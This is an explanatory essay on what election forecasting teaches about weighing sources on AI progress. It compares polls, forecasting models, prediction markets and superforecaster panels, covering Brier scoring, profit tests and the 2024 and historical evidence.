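# Lessons from election forecasting for choosing sources on AI progress

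## How elections and AI progress are forecast, and how forecasts are scored

Election forecasting means estimating, before officials count the votes, who will win and by how much. In the United States, the forecasters include polling firms, statisticians who build models from the polls, traders on betting exchanges, and panels of people with good forecasting records. Crane and Strumpf (2026) report in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* that in the autumn of 2024 the exchanges put Donald Trump's chance of winning 5 to 10 percentage points above the leading poll-based models. The gap was wider on October 29, a week before the vote. Sherwood News listed Trump at 61% on Kalshi and 66% on Polymarket, two of the largest exchanges, while Nate Silver's model, Silver Bulletin, had the race at 50–50 and the main polling averages had Kamala Harris ahead by 1 to 1.5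 points.

Trump won, but how much that one result proves about markets and models is harder to say. The question matters beyond politics because people forecast AI progress with much the same tools. Someone who wants to know whether AI will pass a certain test next year, or when it will match people at most work, can consult measured trends, market prices, surveys of researchers and panels of forecasters, but these disagree too. Elections end on a known date with a count, so anyone can check who was right. Many AI questions can't be checked this way, or won't be for decades.

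### What each source produces

A poll is a survey of a sample of voters, selected or weighted to resemble the electorate. Pollsters mostly ask how people would vote "if the election were held today", according to *Polling Accuracy*, a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body. The result is each candidate's share of voters. For instance, an ABC/Ipsos poll that Fortune (2024) reported in mid-October had Harris at 50% and Trump at 48%. A margin of error of 3 points means that a candidate at 50% probably has true support between 47% and 53%, but the margin covers only random sampling error. Pollsters can also misjudge who refuses to answer and who turns out to vote, and AAPOR's rule of thumb is that the real potential for error is about twice the stated margin.

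A polling average combines many polls into one estimate of the share of voters who currently support a candidate or party. *A field guide to 2026 election forecasts* (Rakich, 2026) describes the usual refinements, which are giving more weight to recent polls and better pollsters and correcting for "house effects", a firm's record of results that lean toward one party. Averaging cancels the noise that differs from poll to poll, but not correlated error, meaning a mistake that many polls share. AAPOR's review of the 2020 election found some evidence that Trump supporters were a little less likely to respond to pollsters. If so, an average of twenty polls will miss by about as much as a single poll.

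A forecasting model is a statistical procedure that turns this share, usually along with data such as fundraising and the partisan lean of the state, into a probability of winning. The share and the probability are both percentages, but they measure different things. In Rakich's example, a candidate at 51% in the polls has a 75% chance of winning. A polling lead of 51 to 49 gives about that chance if final margins scatter around polled margins in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the standard deviation is 6 points, the same lead gives only about a 63% chance. Two modellers can therefore agree on every poll and still publish different odds, because they disagree about how wrong polls tend to be. Journalists have confused the two percentages. Protos' *Crypto election markets and polls show very different odds* (2024) compared Trump's 66% on Polymarket with polling averages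 of 47% to 48%, though a candidate can have 47% of the voters and a 66% chance of winning.

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 61 cents corresponds to a probability of 61%, because a buyer who believes that probability expects to break even, while anyone who thinks the event is more likely has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Prices only roughly match probabilities, though. Two days before the 2024 vote, a Harris contract cost 54 cents and a Trump contract 51 cents on PredictIt, a small exchange (Ma, 2024, *Prediction markets suddenly shift away from Trump as campaign enters final stretch*). These prices add up to $1.05, so a reader has to scale them down to about 51.4% and 48.6%. Participants who stake more money also have more influence on the price, so it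 isn't a simple average of their beliefs. Liquidity, the amount of money ready to trade, determines how far one large order can move the price and how costly it is to move or correct it.

The last source is judgement. A superforecaster is a person chosen for a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in scored tournaments. The company Good Judgment sells forecasts from a panel of superforecasters, and its *The Superforecasters’ Guide to the 2024 Elections* (2024) offered subscribers the panel's view of the race with summaries of the reasoning. Public forecasting sites also collect people's forecasts but are less selective about who takes part. On one such site, Good Judgment Open, the final crowd forecast for *How many electoral votes will Donald Trump win* put 11% on fewer than 235 electoral votes and 46% on 235 to 269, a combined 57% chance that he would fall short of the 270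 needed.

Polls and their averages measure how people currently intend to vote, while models, markets and panels give the probability of an outcome. Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist at the University of Texas, complained in Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling* (2026) about people who compare "a forecasting device with a preference-registering device". The complaint is fair, so the useful comparison is among models, markets and panels. These sources are not independent of one another, since Good Judgment's panel read other people's election forecasts and some of the models in Rakich's guide take market prices as an input.

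### How to score a probability

Anyone can grade a poll by holding it up against the vote count. A probability is more awkward, since a forecaster who gave Trump a 50% chance was not exactly wrong when he won. The usual answer is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

score = (p − o)²

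Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens, which is the square of the 0.3 gap between forecast and outcome, and 0.49 if it doesn't, which is the square of 0.7. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so someone who knows nothing about a two-way race can always score 0.25. Based on their October 29 forecasts, Polymarket scored 0.12, Kalshi 0.15 and Silver's model 0.25. If Harris had won, they would have scored 0.44, 0.37 and 0.25, reversing the ranking.

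Squaring the gap has a purpose. If the true chance of an event is t and a forecaster states p, the average score over many such events works out to

t(1 − t) + (p − t)²

The first term is luck, which nobody can avoid. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it vanishes only when p equals t. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% averages 0.25, no better than a shrug. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when honesty is the best policy in this sense, and Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, set out the general theory. (They add up the squared gaps for every outcome, which doubles the score in a two-way race. It pays to check which version a paper uses before comparing its numbers with another's.)

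The Brier score measures accuracy, while calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. For example, Republicans might win five of ten districts. A forecaster who gives the Republican a 50% chance in every district is perfectly calibrated but gets a poor Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster gives 70% in the five districts that the Republicans win and 30% in the five that they lose. This forecaster is badly calibrated, because events rated at 70% happened every time, but gets a better Brier score of 0.09. Crane and Strumpf draw the same distinction. A calibration check also needs many forecasts, because a single event has no frequency. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports a check on about a million settled questions from four platforms, far more than presidential elections will ever supply.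 The forecasts generally matched the rate at which events occurred but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

Another complication is that forecasts change daily during a campaign. Crane and Strumpf score each day's probability and average the scores. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, object that such an average can reward a flaw in a model. Suppose a forecast drifts toward one candidate for a bad reason and then predictably drifts back. If that candidate wins, the days of drift improve the score. Something similar happened in 2024. Silver's model assumed Harris would gain in the polls after the Democratic convention. When her polls stayed flat, the model lowered her chances, and its forecast moved toward Trump for two weeks before returning.

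Sethi and colleagues prefer a profit test, which checks whether a trader who believes forecaster A's probabilities would make money trading at forecaster B's prices. On October 29, Kalshi's price for a Trump contract was 61 cents. Someone who believed Silver's 50% would have bought the other side at 39 cents, expecting a profit of 11 cents, and lost all 39. Someone who believed Polymarket's 66% would have bought Trump and gained 39 cents. In a version where the trader keeps adjusting the holding, the trader doesn't profit from a spurious drift in the forecast, because they buy as the forecast rises, sell as it falls back, and end up where they began if the price hasn't moved. Crane and Strumpf use a simpler rule, in which the trader buys one contract per day and each contract is counted at its final value. Under that rule the trader can still profit from a spurious drift, because contracts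 bought during the drift pay out if the candidate wins.

Trading profit is a limited test of accuracy because a forecast can make money even when it is less accurate than the market. Gu and colleagues give the example of an event with a true chance of 60%, a market price of 50 cents and a forecaster who says 90%. The forecast is off by 30 points and the market by only 10, yet buying at 50 cents something worth 60 earns 10 cents on average. In a two-way race, a forecast closer to the truth than the price is always on the correct side of the price, so betting on it pays on average, before fees. A trader's profit therefore shows that the forecast was on the right side of the market, but not that it was more accurate. Fees and bet sizes also affect profit. Gu and colleagues point to a leaderboard on which AI systems trade on their own forecasts, where every system lost money although several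 had better scores than the market.

The test does measure whether a forecast adds information beyond the price, which is what matters to someone who can already see the price. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who helped build *The Economist*'s model, accepts this reasoning in a blog post about *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Gelman, 2025). He also notes that public forecasts presumably influence prices, and that a single national election is still a sample of one, however many days of data it yields.

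### The counterparts for AI

AI progress has no polling day, but each of these sources has a rough equivalent. The closest equivalent to a poll is a measurement of where AI stands now, such as a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or data on how many people and firms use AI. METR, an independent evaluator, publishes a widely followed series of estimates of models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of expert human effort, that it completes at a given success rate. Trend extrapolation continues such a series into the future. It is the equivalent of an election forecasting model, though it is often little more than a curve through past scores.

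Exchanges also list AI contracts. Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* pays if any model reaches a stated score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, by the end of 2026. By May 2026 it had drawn about $89,000 from 378 traders, compared with about $3.6 billion for Polymarket's 2024 presidential market. Model releases attract more money. *When Will We Reach AGI* (Drew) puts the betting on one OpenAI release at nearly $10 million. Forecasting sites do a similar job without contracts. On Metaculus, people post probabilities, which the site pools into a "Community Prediction". The site also maintains a group of top professional forecasters, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains. AI systems now compete on Metaculus too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten bots finished 0.26 points per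 question behind a team of ten professionals, a statistical tie.

Judgement-based forecasts of AI progress again come from superforecaster panels, and also from expert surveys, which ask specialists when or whether something will happen. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that both groups gave in April and May 2026. Some of its questions had a short horizon, the time between a forecast and its resolution (the settling of the question by a stated rule). For example, it asked how long METR's longest time horizon would be by the end of the year. Other questions asked for AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

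| Part played | In elections | For AI | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the present | Polls, polling averages | Benchmark scores, usage data | A level as of today |
| Statistical forecast | Forecasting models | Trend extrapolation | A future level, date or probability |
| Open contest of opinion | Prediction markets | AI contracts, forecasting sites | A price or pooled probability |
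| Selected judgement | Superforecaster panels | Superforecaster panels, expert surveys | Probabilities or dates, often with reasons |

The comparison between election forecasting and AI forecasting is weakest for polls and expert surveys, even though these look the most alike. Pollsters ask voters what they themselves intend to do, and those intentions, added up, decide the election. A researcher asked when AI will match people at most work is predicting something that no respondent decides. Surveying ten times as many researchers gives a more precise estimate of what researchers think, but it doesn't reduce the errors they share. An expert survey is more like the less common poll question that AAPOR mentions, about who people think will win.

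Benchmarks are also an imperfect stand-in for polls. A poll measures, with error, the same quantity that the election will settle. A benchmark score measures the quantity being forecast only when the question is about that benchmark. If the question is whether AI can do most human work, the score is indirect evidence, and someone has to argue that the two are linked.

Forecasts of AI progress can also differ because their questions are settled differently. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows a contract on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, priced at 44% for "before 2030" in spring 2026. The contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, so the price reflects expectations about both the technology and the company's announcements. The Forecasting Research Institute's question settles when more than half of its own panel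 agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a limited cost. Its median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. The two forecasts are far apart, but they answer different questions, so neither is evidence that the other is wrong. The profit test can't decide between them either, because it works only where a forecast and a market refer to the same event, as Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2024) specify in *Evaluating Prediction Mechanisms*.

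## The case for prediction markets

Economists have argued for prediction markets for decades. In 2008, 22 of them, including Kenneth Arrow and Vernon Smith, published a statement in *Science* calling such markets a "potent research tool", according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026). They gave elections as an example because they thought market prices could improve on poll-based forecasts.

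The argument begins with the difference between a pollster, who asks people how they would vote, and a trader, who makes money only by predicting how everyone else will. "What people care about is who's going to win," the statistician Harry Crane told Fortune in October 2024.

Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, give further reasons to expect accurate prices. Traders back their opinions with money, and they presumably risk more when they are surer. Anyone who learns something first can profit by trading on it, which gives people a reason to look for new information. Traders who judge badly lose money and may drop out. The price can also change with every trade, while a poll is usually at least a day old when it comes out.

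Prediction markets can be accurate even when most traders are biased. In 1988 the University of Iowa opened an election market to its own members, who were not representative of the American electorate, but the prices were still accurate. Robert Forsythe and colleagues proposed the marginal-trader hypothesis in 1992 to explain this. As Crane and Strumpf summarise it, the average participant shows the familiar biases, but a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price. They can do this because they trade whenever the price is wrong.

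Here is how one correction works, with invented numbers. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance of a Trump win, and a Trump contract costs 60 cents. After Harris does well in a debate, many of her supporters bet against Trump, and the price falls to 50 cents. The exchange now lists 20,000 Trump contracts for sale at each of four prices: 50, 53, 56 and 59 cents.

1. A careful trader who still believes 60% buys the 20,000 contracts at 50 cents for $10,000. Each is worth 60 cents on average, so the expected profit is $2,000.
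2. With those gone, the cheapest offer is 53 cents. The trader buys again, expecting 7 cents per contract ($1,400), and then buys at 56 cents, expecting 4 cents ($800).
3. At 59 cents the expected gain is one cent, which fees and the risk of losing would swallow, so the trader stops.
4. The cheapest contract now costs 59 cents, and anyone who looks up the price sees something close to 60% again.

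The trader has spent $31,800 for an expected profit of $4,200, which comes from the people who sold Trump shares too cheaply. The trader can also sell before the election, for example if buyers are offering 60 cents the next day.

The trader needs enough money and permission to bet it. PredictIt limits each trader to $850 per contract, which would buy 1,700 of the 60,000 contracts. It would take 38 such traders to make the same correction. But if the Harris supporters' 50% was closer to the truth, the same four steps make the price less accurate.

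### New York and Iowa

New Yorkers bet openly on presidential elections from the 1880s until the 1940s, mainly on the Curb Market outside the New York Stock Exchange. Newspapers printed the odds, often with the names and stakes of large bettors. *Historical Presidential Betting Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2004) concludes that these markets forecast remarkably well and were fairly efficient, despite attempts to manipulate the odds. In KUNC's *The Strange History of Betting on Elections* (2015), Paul Rhode says the markets failed once in the 15 elections from 1884 to 1940.

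The betting markets' failure came in 1916, when Americans staked the equivalent of more than $200 million. New York betting closed with the Republican, Charles Evans Hughes, as a 10–8 favourite, according to The Spokesman-Review's *100 years ago in Spokane*, but Woodrow Wilson won. Those odds imply about a 56% chance, so bettors were far from sure that Hughes would win. Crane and Strumpf add that the New York prices were well calibrated over the whole period.

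The betting markets had weak competition, though, because pollsters took no representative samples before 1935 and the only rivals were informal straw polls. Rhode and Strumpf think the rise of scientific polling is a large part of why the markets disappeared. The New York record is good evidence that betting can combine scattered knowledge into a price, but it can't show that the price would have beaten a good polling average, because none existed then.

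The Iowa Electronic Markets, which grew out of the 1988 experiment, can be compared directly with modern polls. Traders there invest between $5 and $500. The contracts in this comparison pay $1 multiplied by a candidate's share of the vote, so a contract on a candidate who gets 52% pays 52 cents. A price of 52 cents is therefore a forecast of a 52% share.

Berg and colleagues, who direct the Iowa markets, collected 964 national polls from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They excluded third parties and undecided voters and compared each poll with the market's closing price on the last day of interviewing, before traders could have seen the poll's result. They recorded which was closer to the final split between the two main parties and counted ties in the poll's favor.

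The market was closer to the election result than the polls in 74% of comparisons. Its average error was 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the polls. More than 100 days before the election, the average errors were 2.7 points for the market and 4.5 for the polls, and in the last five days they were 1.1 and 1.6. Replacing single polls with a moving average of five changed little.

Part of the market's advantage came from its steadiness during party conventions. A candidate's poll numbers usually jump during the party's convention and then fall back, but Iowa prices showed no strong jumps. The market did best between 66 and 100 days before the election, when it beat the polls in 84% of comparisons, and seven of the ten conventions fell in that period.

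The result is weaker than it looks because Berg and colleagues compared the market with raw polls. A forecaster who knows that jumps in the polls after party conventions fade can correct for them without a market, and the political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien dispute the market's advantage on these grounds. Berg and colleagues used raw polls because they wanted evidence that would also apply to subjects without a long record from which to build a correction.

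The Iowa markets were also tiny, with traders exchanging about $46,000 worth of vote-share contracts in the whole 2004 campaign. If sums like that were enough to produce good prices, large rewards can't be the main reason for them. It may have mattered more that traders had to predict the result, while poll respondents only stated a preference.

### The 2024 presidential race

The most detailed modern evidence comes from Crane and Strumpf's working paper of October 2026, which compared eight forecasters over the last month of the 2024 campaign, from October 7 to November 5. Five were markets in a broad sense: Polymarket, Kalshi, PredictIt, the British exchange Betfair, and a consensus of about two dozen UK bookmakers. The other three were poll-based models from Silver Bulletin, FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist*.

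Average daily Brier scores from Crane and Strumpf (a dash means that the source did not forecast the full set of contests):

| Source | President, national | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | – |
| Betfair | 0.176 | 0.191 | – | – |
| UK bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 | – | – |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
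| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

Every market beat every model in the national race, but the national scores mostly reflect the average chance each source gave Trump. That average was 59.5% on Polymarket, about 57% on Kalshi, 53% on PredictIt and 50% to 51% in the models. A forecaster who said 57% every day would score 0.43², or 0.185, which is Kalshi's score. The national comparison therefore rests on a single outcome, Trump's win, which favored the markets because PredictIt leaned toward him by 3 points and the other four by 7 to 10, while the models hardly leaned at all.

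How much should one outcome move anybody? Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* has a worked answer. Its author had been 90% sure before the vote that Metaculus, at 50%, was right and Polymarket, at 60%, was wrong. A Trump win was a little likelier if Polymarket was right, so the win should lower that confidence:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.88

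The author's confidence should fall from 90% to 88%. The arithmetic is correct, and it applies equally to people who started out on Polymarket's side. In other elections, forecasting models have done better than markets. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* reports that FiveThirtyEight scored better than Polymarket and PredictIt in the 2022 midterms.

Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues (2025), in *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?*, also judge Polymarket more accurate than the polls for 2024, particularly in the swing states. Their comparison adds little, because it compares Polymarket's probability of a Trump win with the polls' vote shares, and these measure different things.

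The state results are weaker evidence than they look. Kalshi scored better than both models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so any source that leaned toward him everywhere gained seven times for the same reason. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge in an appendix that the state and Senate calls are "largely the same realization" as the national one. In Michigan, no market or model beat a constant 50% forecast, which would score 0.25. Polymarket matched it, and the others did worse.

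The Senate races are more informative because their winners came from both parties. In those races, the markets' advantage over FiveThirtyEight almost disappears (0.090 versus 0.094), though *The Economist* was further behind.

Crane and Strumpf's profit test, in which a trader buys one Kalshi contract a day, gives the same ranking with more dramatic numbers. In the national race, a trader who believed *The Economist* lost 100 cents per dollar staked, and one who believed Silver Bulletin or FiveThirtyEight lost 92. A loss of 100 cents means the model gave Trump a lower chance than Kalshi's price implied every day, so the trader always bought Harris and ended up with nothing. The size of the loss therefore comes from the election result and is weak evidence of how bad the model was. In the Senate races, a trader who believed FiveThirtyEight gained 5 cents per dollar, and one who believed *The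 Economist* lost 7.

The ranking reversed in the House of Representatives, where FiveThirtyEight's model beat Kalshi. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts on October 31, six days before the vote. They drew $236,000, about $10,000 per district, while the two main presidential contracts drew $168 million. FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 on the districts to Kalshi's 0.241 (lower is better) and did better in 20 of the 24. A trader who bet on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have gained 58 cents per dollar. The model also beat both Kalshi and Polymarket on which party would control the House.

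Crane and Strumpf read this as support for their theory, because a careful trader has little reason to study a district when there is so little money to win. They admit that the sample is too small to distinguish the effect of a thin market from that of a bad week. The contracts were also new, so traders had little time to correct the prices.

Other research finds a weaker link between trading volume and accuracy. Asterisk (2026) covered thousands of contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that higher volume went with more accurate prices only in contracts that ran for 90 days or more. The magazine suggests that a contract can have high volume because a few people stake thousands of dollars each, rather than because many people are trading.

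### Whose opinions were in the price

Prediction markets leaned toward Trump in 2024. Traders might have known something the models missed, or they might have just liked Trump. Critics favoured the second explanation because traders differ demographically from voters. They were right about the demographics, as 86% of election traders on Kalshi were men and half were under 30.

Crane and Strumpf tested the critics' conclusion with anonymised records of Kalshi's election trading from October 4 to Election Day, covering about $338 million of purchases. Kalshi supplied the records and has an obvious interest in the result, but the accuracy scores are based on public prices.

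They sorted traders by number of trades, on the idea that someone who makes a single trade may be betting to support a candidate, while someone who makes thousands is trying to earn a living. People with one trade put 73% of their money on Harris and lost 56 cents per dollar traded. People with more than 5,000 trades put 64% on Trump and earned 1.5 cents per dollar.

The records don't list traders' parties, so Crane and Strumpf inferred them from the vote in each trader's home zip code. A trader from a zip code that voted 80–20 for Trump counted as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. Among people who made one trade, inferred Republicans put 6.8 percentage points more of their money on Republican candidates than inferred Democrats did. The gap was 4.5 points among people who made 11 to 100 trades, and there was no gap among those who made more than 100.

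Kalshi's money also came mostly from Democratic areas. Weighted by trading volume, the average trader's zip code voted 28% Republican. If traders had backed their neighbours' candidate, the price would have favoured Harris.

Crane and Strumpf found a similar pattern in other markets. They traced 80 people named in newspapers as bettors on the 1900 election and found that all were men and 44% were bankers or brokers, yet that market was accurate too. On PredictIt in 2016, where the $850 limit stops heavy traders from dominating, bets split more clearly along party lines. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%. People who had donated to Hillary Clinton's campaign bought more Trump contracts than otherwise similar traders did, which Crane and Strumpf interpret as insurance against a result they feared. Trump contracts traded at 22 cents on PredictIt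 the day before he won.

This is a good answer to the claim that a skewed crowd must produce a skewed price. It is weaker evidence that unbiased, well-informed traders set the price, partly because Crane and Strumpf measure trading volume. They attribute 93% of it to people with more than 100 trades, but volume counts a dollar again each time a fast trader reuses it.

The paper also lists how much each group spent on buying the two main presidential contracts, which Crane and Strumpf themselves call the natural measure of new money. By that measure, people with 100 or fewer trades supplied about $77 million of $169 million, or 45%. The choice matters in their own model, where the price is an average of traders' beliefs weighted by money. Suppose, for illustration, that casual traders believed in a 40% chance of a Trump win and heavy traders in 60%. Weighting by volume gives a price of 59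 cents, but weighting by purchases gives 51. (Casual traders were not that far from the rest in practice. Those with between 2 and 100 trades put more than half their money on Trump.)

Four-fifths of the heavy traders' volume came from people who held both sides of the same contract. Many such traders earn the small difference between buying and selling prices and don't need a view of who will win. Their neutral trading keeps partisanship out of the price but adds no information. Heavy traders who took one side did show a partisan gap of 4.8 points. They also picked the winner more often than the prices they paid implied, but Crane and Strumpf say that one election isn't enough evidence to rule out luck.

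The last difficulty is that prices may have been set mainly on platforms other than Kalshi. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) used methods from stock-market research to test which of nine betting platforms led price changes in 2024. Polymarket and Betfair accounted for nearly 85% of the "information shares", a standard measure of how much each venue contributes to a common price. So the Kalshi records cover traders on an exchange that was largely following others, and Crane and Strumpf have no comparable records for Polymarket.

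Polymarket had its own problem, a single French trader known as Théo, whose position press reports put at more than $30 million. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that Théo bet $42 million on Republican victories through four accounts and at one point held more than 20% of the contracts that paid out if Trump won. The largest holder of Harris contracts had 7%.

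Many people suspected manipulation. Rajiv Sethi suggested it to the *Wall Street Journal* but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive became known. Attempts to manipulate smaller markets have usually failed. For example, the University of Iowa's *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices* (2013) mentions two researchers who tried and failed to do this in the 2000 presidential market.

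A sincere trader with that much money can still distort a price. Polymarket's average was 2.4 points above Kalshi's. If Théo caused the whole gap, Polymarket's price without him would have been close to Kalshi's, which still beat the models. But Astral Codex Ten suspects that the smaller markets were copying Polymarket, in which case Théo may have raised their prices too. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate his effect on prices.

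The 2024 trading records are consistent with two views of Théo. Believers in the marginal-trader hypothesis can see him as the careful trader in the worked example, with enough money to correct the price alone, while sceptics can see him as one man with an opinion who happened to be right.

### A less flattering study of the same markets

In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 political contracts on four exchanges over the last five weeks of the same campaign. They found that 93% of PredictIt's contracts predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. Crane and Strumpf's ranking was nearly the reverse, with Polymarket the best of the markets and PredictIt the worst.

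The studies cover different questions. Crane and Strumpf scored forecasts of who would win particular offices. A later abstract of *Prediction Markets?* specifies that the percentages for Kalshi and Polymarket are averages over all active political markets. Many of those markets were on unusual questions, such as the exact winning margin or whether a candidate would use a certain word in a speech. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that these were the least accurate.

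The choice of questions can change an exchange's accuracy score even when its prices are the same. If one exchange lists ten easy races and gets them all right, it scores 100%. If another lists the same ten at the same prices, plus ten questions as unpredictable as coin tosses, it gets about 15 of 20 right, or 75%.

When Clinton and Huang control for the type of question, Kalshi and Polymarket do not differ significantly in accuracy. PredictIt is still more accurate than both, so the mix of questions doesn't fully explain the differences between the markets.

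The two studies also score the exchanges differently. Clinton and Huang report how often a market favored the eventual outcome on the eve of the election, so a price of 53 cents on the winner counts the same as one of 60. Crane and Strumpf use Brier scores averaged over a month, which reward the higher price. PredictIt's cautious 53% therefore hurts its score a lot in Crane and Strumpf's study but not in Clinton and Huang's. Crane and Strumpf's comparison is fairer for a given race because it scores the exchanges on the same contests and days, but for PredictIt it covers only the national race, two states and two Senate seats. Clinton and Huang's figures are the better guide to how far to trust a political contract picked at random from an exchange's website.

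Kalshi rejected the findings. Its spokesman told DL News that calibration is "the true way to measure accuracy" and that Kalshi's is nearly perfect. But calibration and accuracy are separate measures. Clinton replied that the study was mainly about efficiency, meaning whether prices respond sensibly to new information.

The markets look inefficient. The prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract should add up to $1, but on 62 of the 65 days before the election they did not. If someone can buy one at 58 cents and the other at 40, the pair costs 98 cents and pays $1 whoever wins. Traders are supposed to eliminate such guaranteed profits quickly, but there was more of this profit available in the last two weeks, when the most people were watching. Daily price changes on different exchanges were only weakly related. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a rise one day tended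 to precede a fall the next, which Clinton and Huang interpret as overreaction.

Some of this evidence is less damning than it sounds. Contracts for a Democratic win by 6% to 7% and a Republican win by 6% to 7% should both rise if traders come to think a very close race is less likely, but DL News lists it as an error that they sometimes rose together. And a guaranteed profit of two cents may not be worth pursuing after fees, since the money is tied up on two exchanges until the contracts settle.

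Crane and Strumpf say that Kalshi and Polymarket prices tracked each other closely. This seems to contradict Clinton and Huang, but both can be right. Two prices can stay within three points of each other for a month while their daily movements are unrelated, because most of those movements are small and soon reversed.

A 3-point pricing error would matter to a trader with a million dollars, but it hardly matters to a reader who only wants to know whether the race is closer to 50% or 60%. An error that size adds only 0.0009 to the average Brier score, while the gap between Kalshi and the best model in the national race was 0.056. The reader wants to know whether all the markets were 10 points too high, and comparing the exchanges with one another can't reveal an error they share.

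## The case for polls and the models built on them

When every exchange makes the same error, it probably comes from information that all traders share, and most of what traders know about voters comes from polls. A trader who buys after a strong poll helps spread its result, but the pollster gathered the information from voters. Nate Silver advises Polymarket and so has a reason to promote markets, yet he rejects the idea that they can replace polls in *SBSQ #26* (Silver, 2025).

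Two days before the November 2026 midterms, polls and prediction market prices both pointed to a Democratic wave. In *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory* (Croucher, 2026), the political scientist Alan Abramowitz of Emory University said that markets largely track the polls and pundits, and Gelman described prices as bettors' reading of the polls plus clues such as early voting. On Election Day, Silver compared Polymarket's odds with the final Silver Bulletin forecasts and found that they differed by only 3 points in the average state. He called this "pretty insane agreement", as quoted in *Nate Silver Reveals 'Insane' Pattern in Final Election Forecasts* (Forster, 2026).

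Close agreement doesn't prove that the traders were copying, since traders and modellers could have reached the same odds separately. A better test is whether market prices improve on the polls when the two differ. Erikson and Wlezien, who dispute the Iowa markets' advantage, have run that test twice.

### What a poll lead is worth

Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accept that Iowa market prices beat raw polls. In their data for 1988 to 2004, the vote-share price missed the result by 2.41 points on average and the latest poll by 4.46, and the price was closer on 75% of days. But they call this comparison unfair, because early leads usually shrink and anyone who knows the history of polling would discount a lead before using it as a forecast.

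They worked out the discount from nearly every national presidential poll since 1952. For each of the last 200 days of a campaign, they compared the polls on that day in past elections with the eventual votes and fitted a line:

V = α + β × P

P is the incumbent party's share in the polls minus 50, and V is its share of the final vote minus 50. β is the fraction of a lead that tends to survive. It is a little under 0.4 when the election is 200 days away and rises as the vote approaches. α is positive early in the campaign, because early polls tend to understate support for the party that holds the White House.

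Suppose the incumbent has 60% in the polls 200 days before the vote. If β is 0.4, and ignoring α, the projected share is 50 + 0.4 × 10, or 54%. If the incumbent ends up with 54%, a market price of 55 cents is much closer than the raw poll's 60%, but slightly less accurate than the adjusted poll.

To avoid hindsight, Erikson and Wlezien used only earlier elections to set each year's discount. They also used only polls that had finished at least two days before each market price, so traders had a chance to see the same numbers. Under these rules, the adjusted polls came closer to the result than Iowa's vote-share prices in three of the five elections.

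Their second test used Iowa's winner-take-all contracts, which pay $1 if a candidate wins the popular vote. To compare polls with these prices, they turned each projection into a probability based on the size of past errors. If the projection is 54% and similar projections have scattered around the result with a standard deviation of 4 points, the incumbent has about an 84% chance of getting more than half the vote. The adjusted polls beat these prices in all four elections from 1992 to 2004, and 87% of the time overall, according to Croucher. Traders expected more upheaval than campaigns usually produce, so they overpaid for candidates who were behind, as racetrack bettors do for long shots.

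The 87% comes from hundreds of daily comparisons, but only four elections. The adjusted polls also gave front-runners higher chances of winning than the prices did, which scores well whenever the front-runner wins. One dramatic comeback could have changed the figure a lot.

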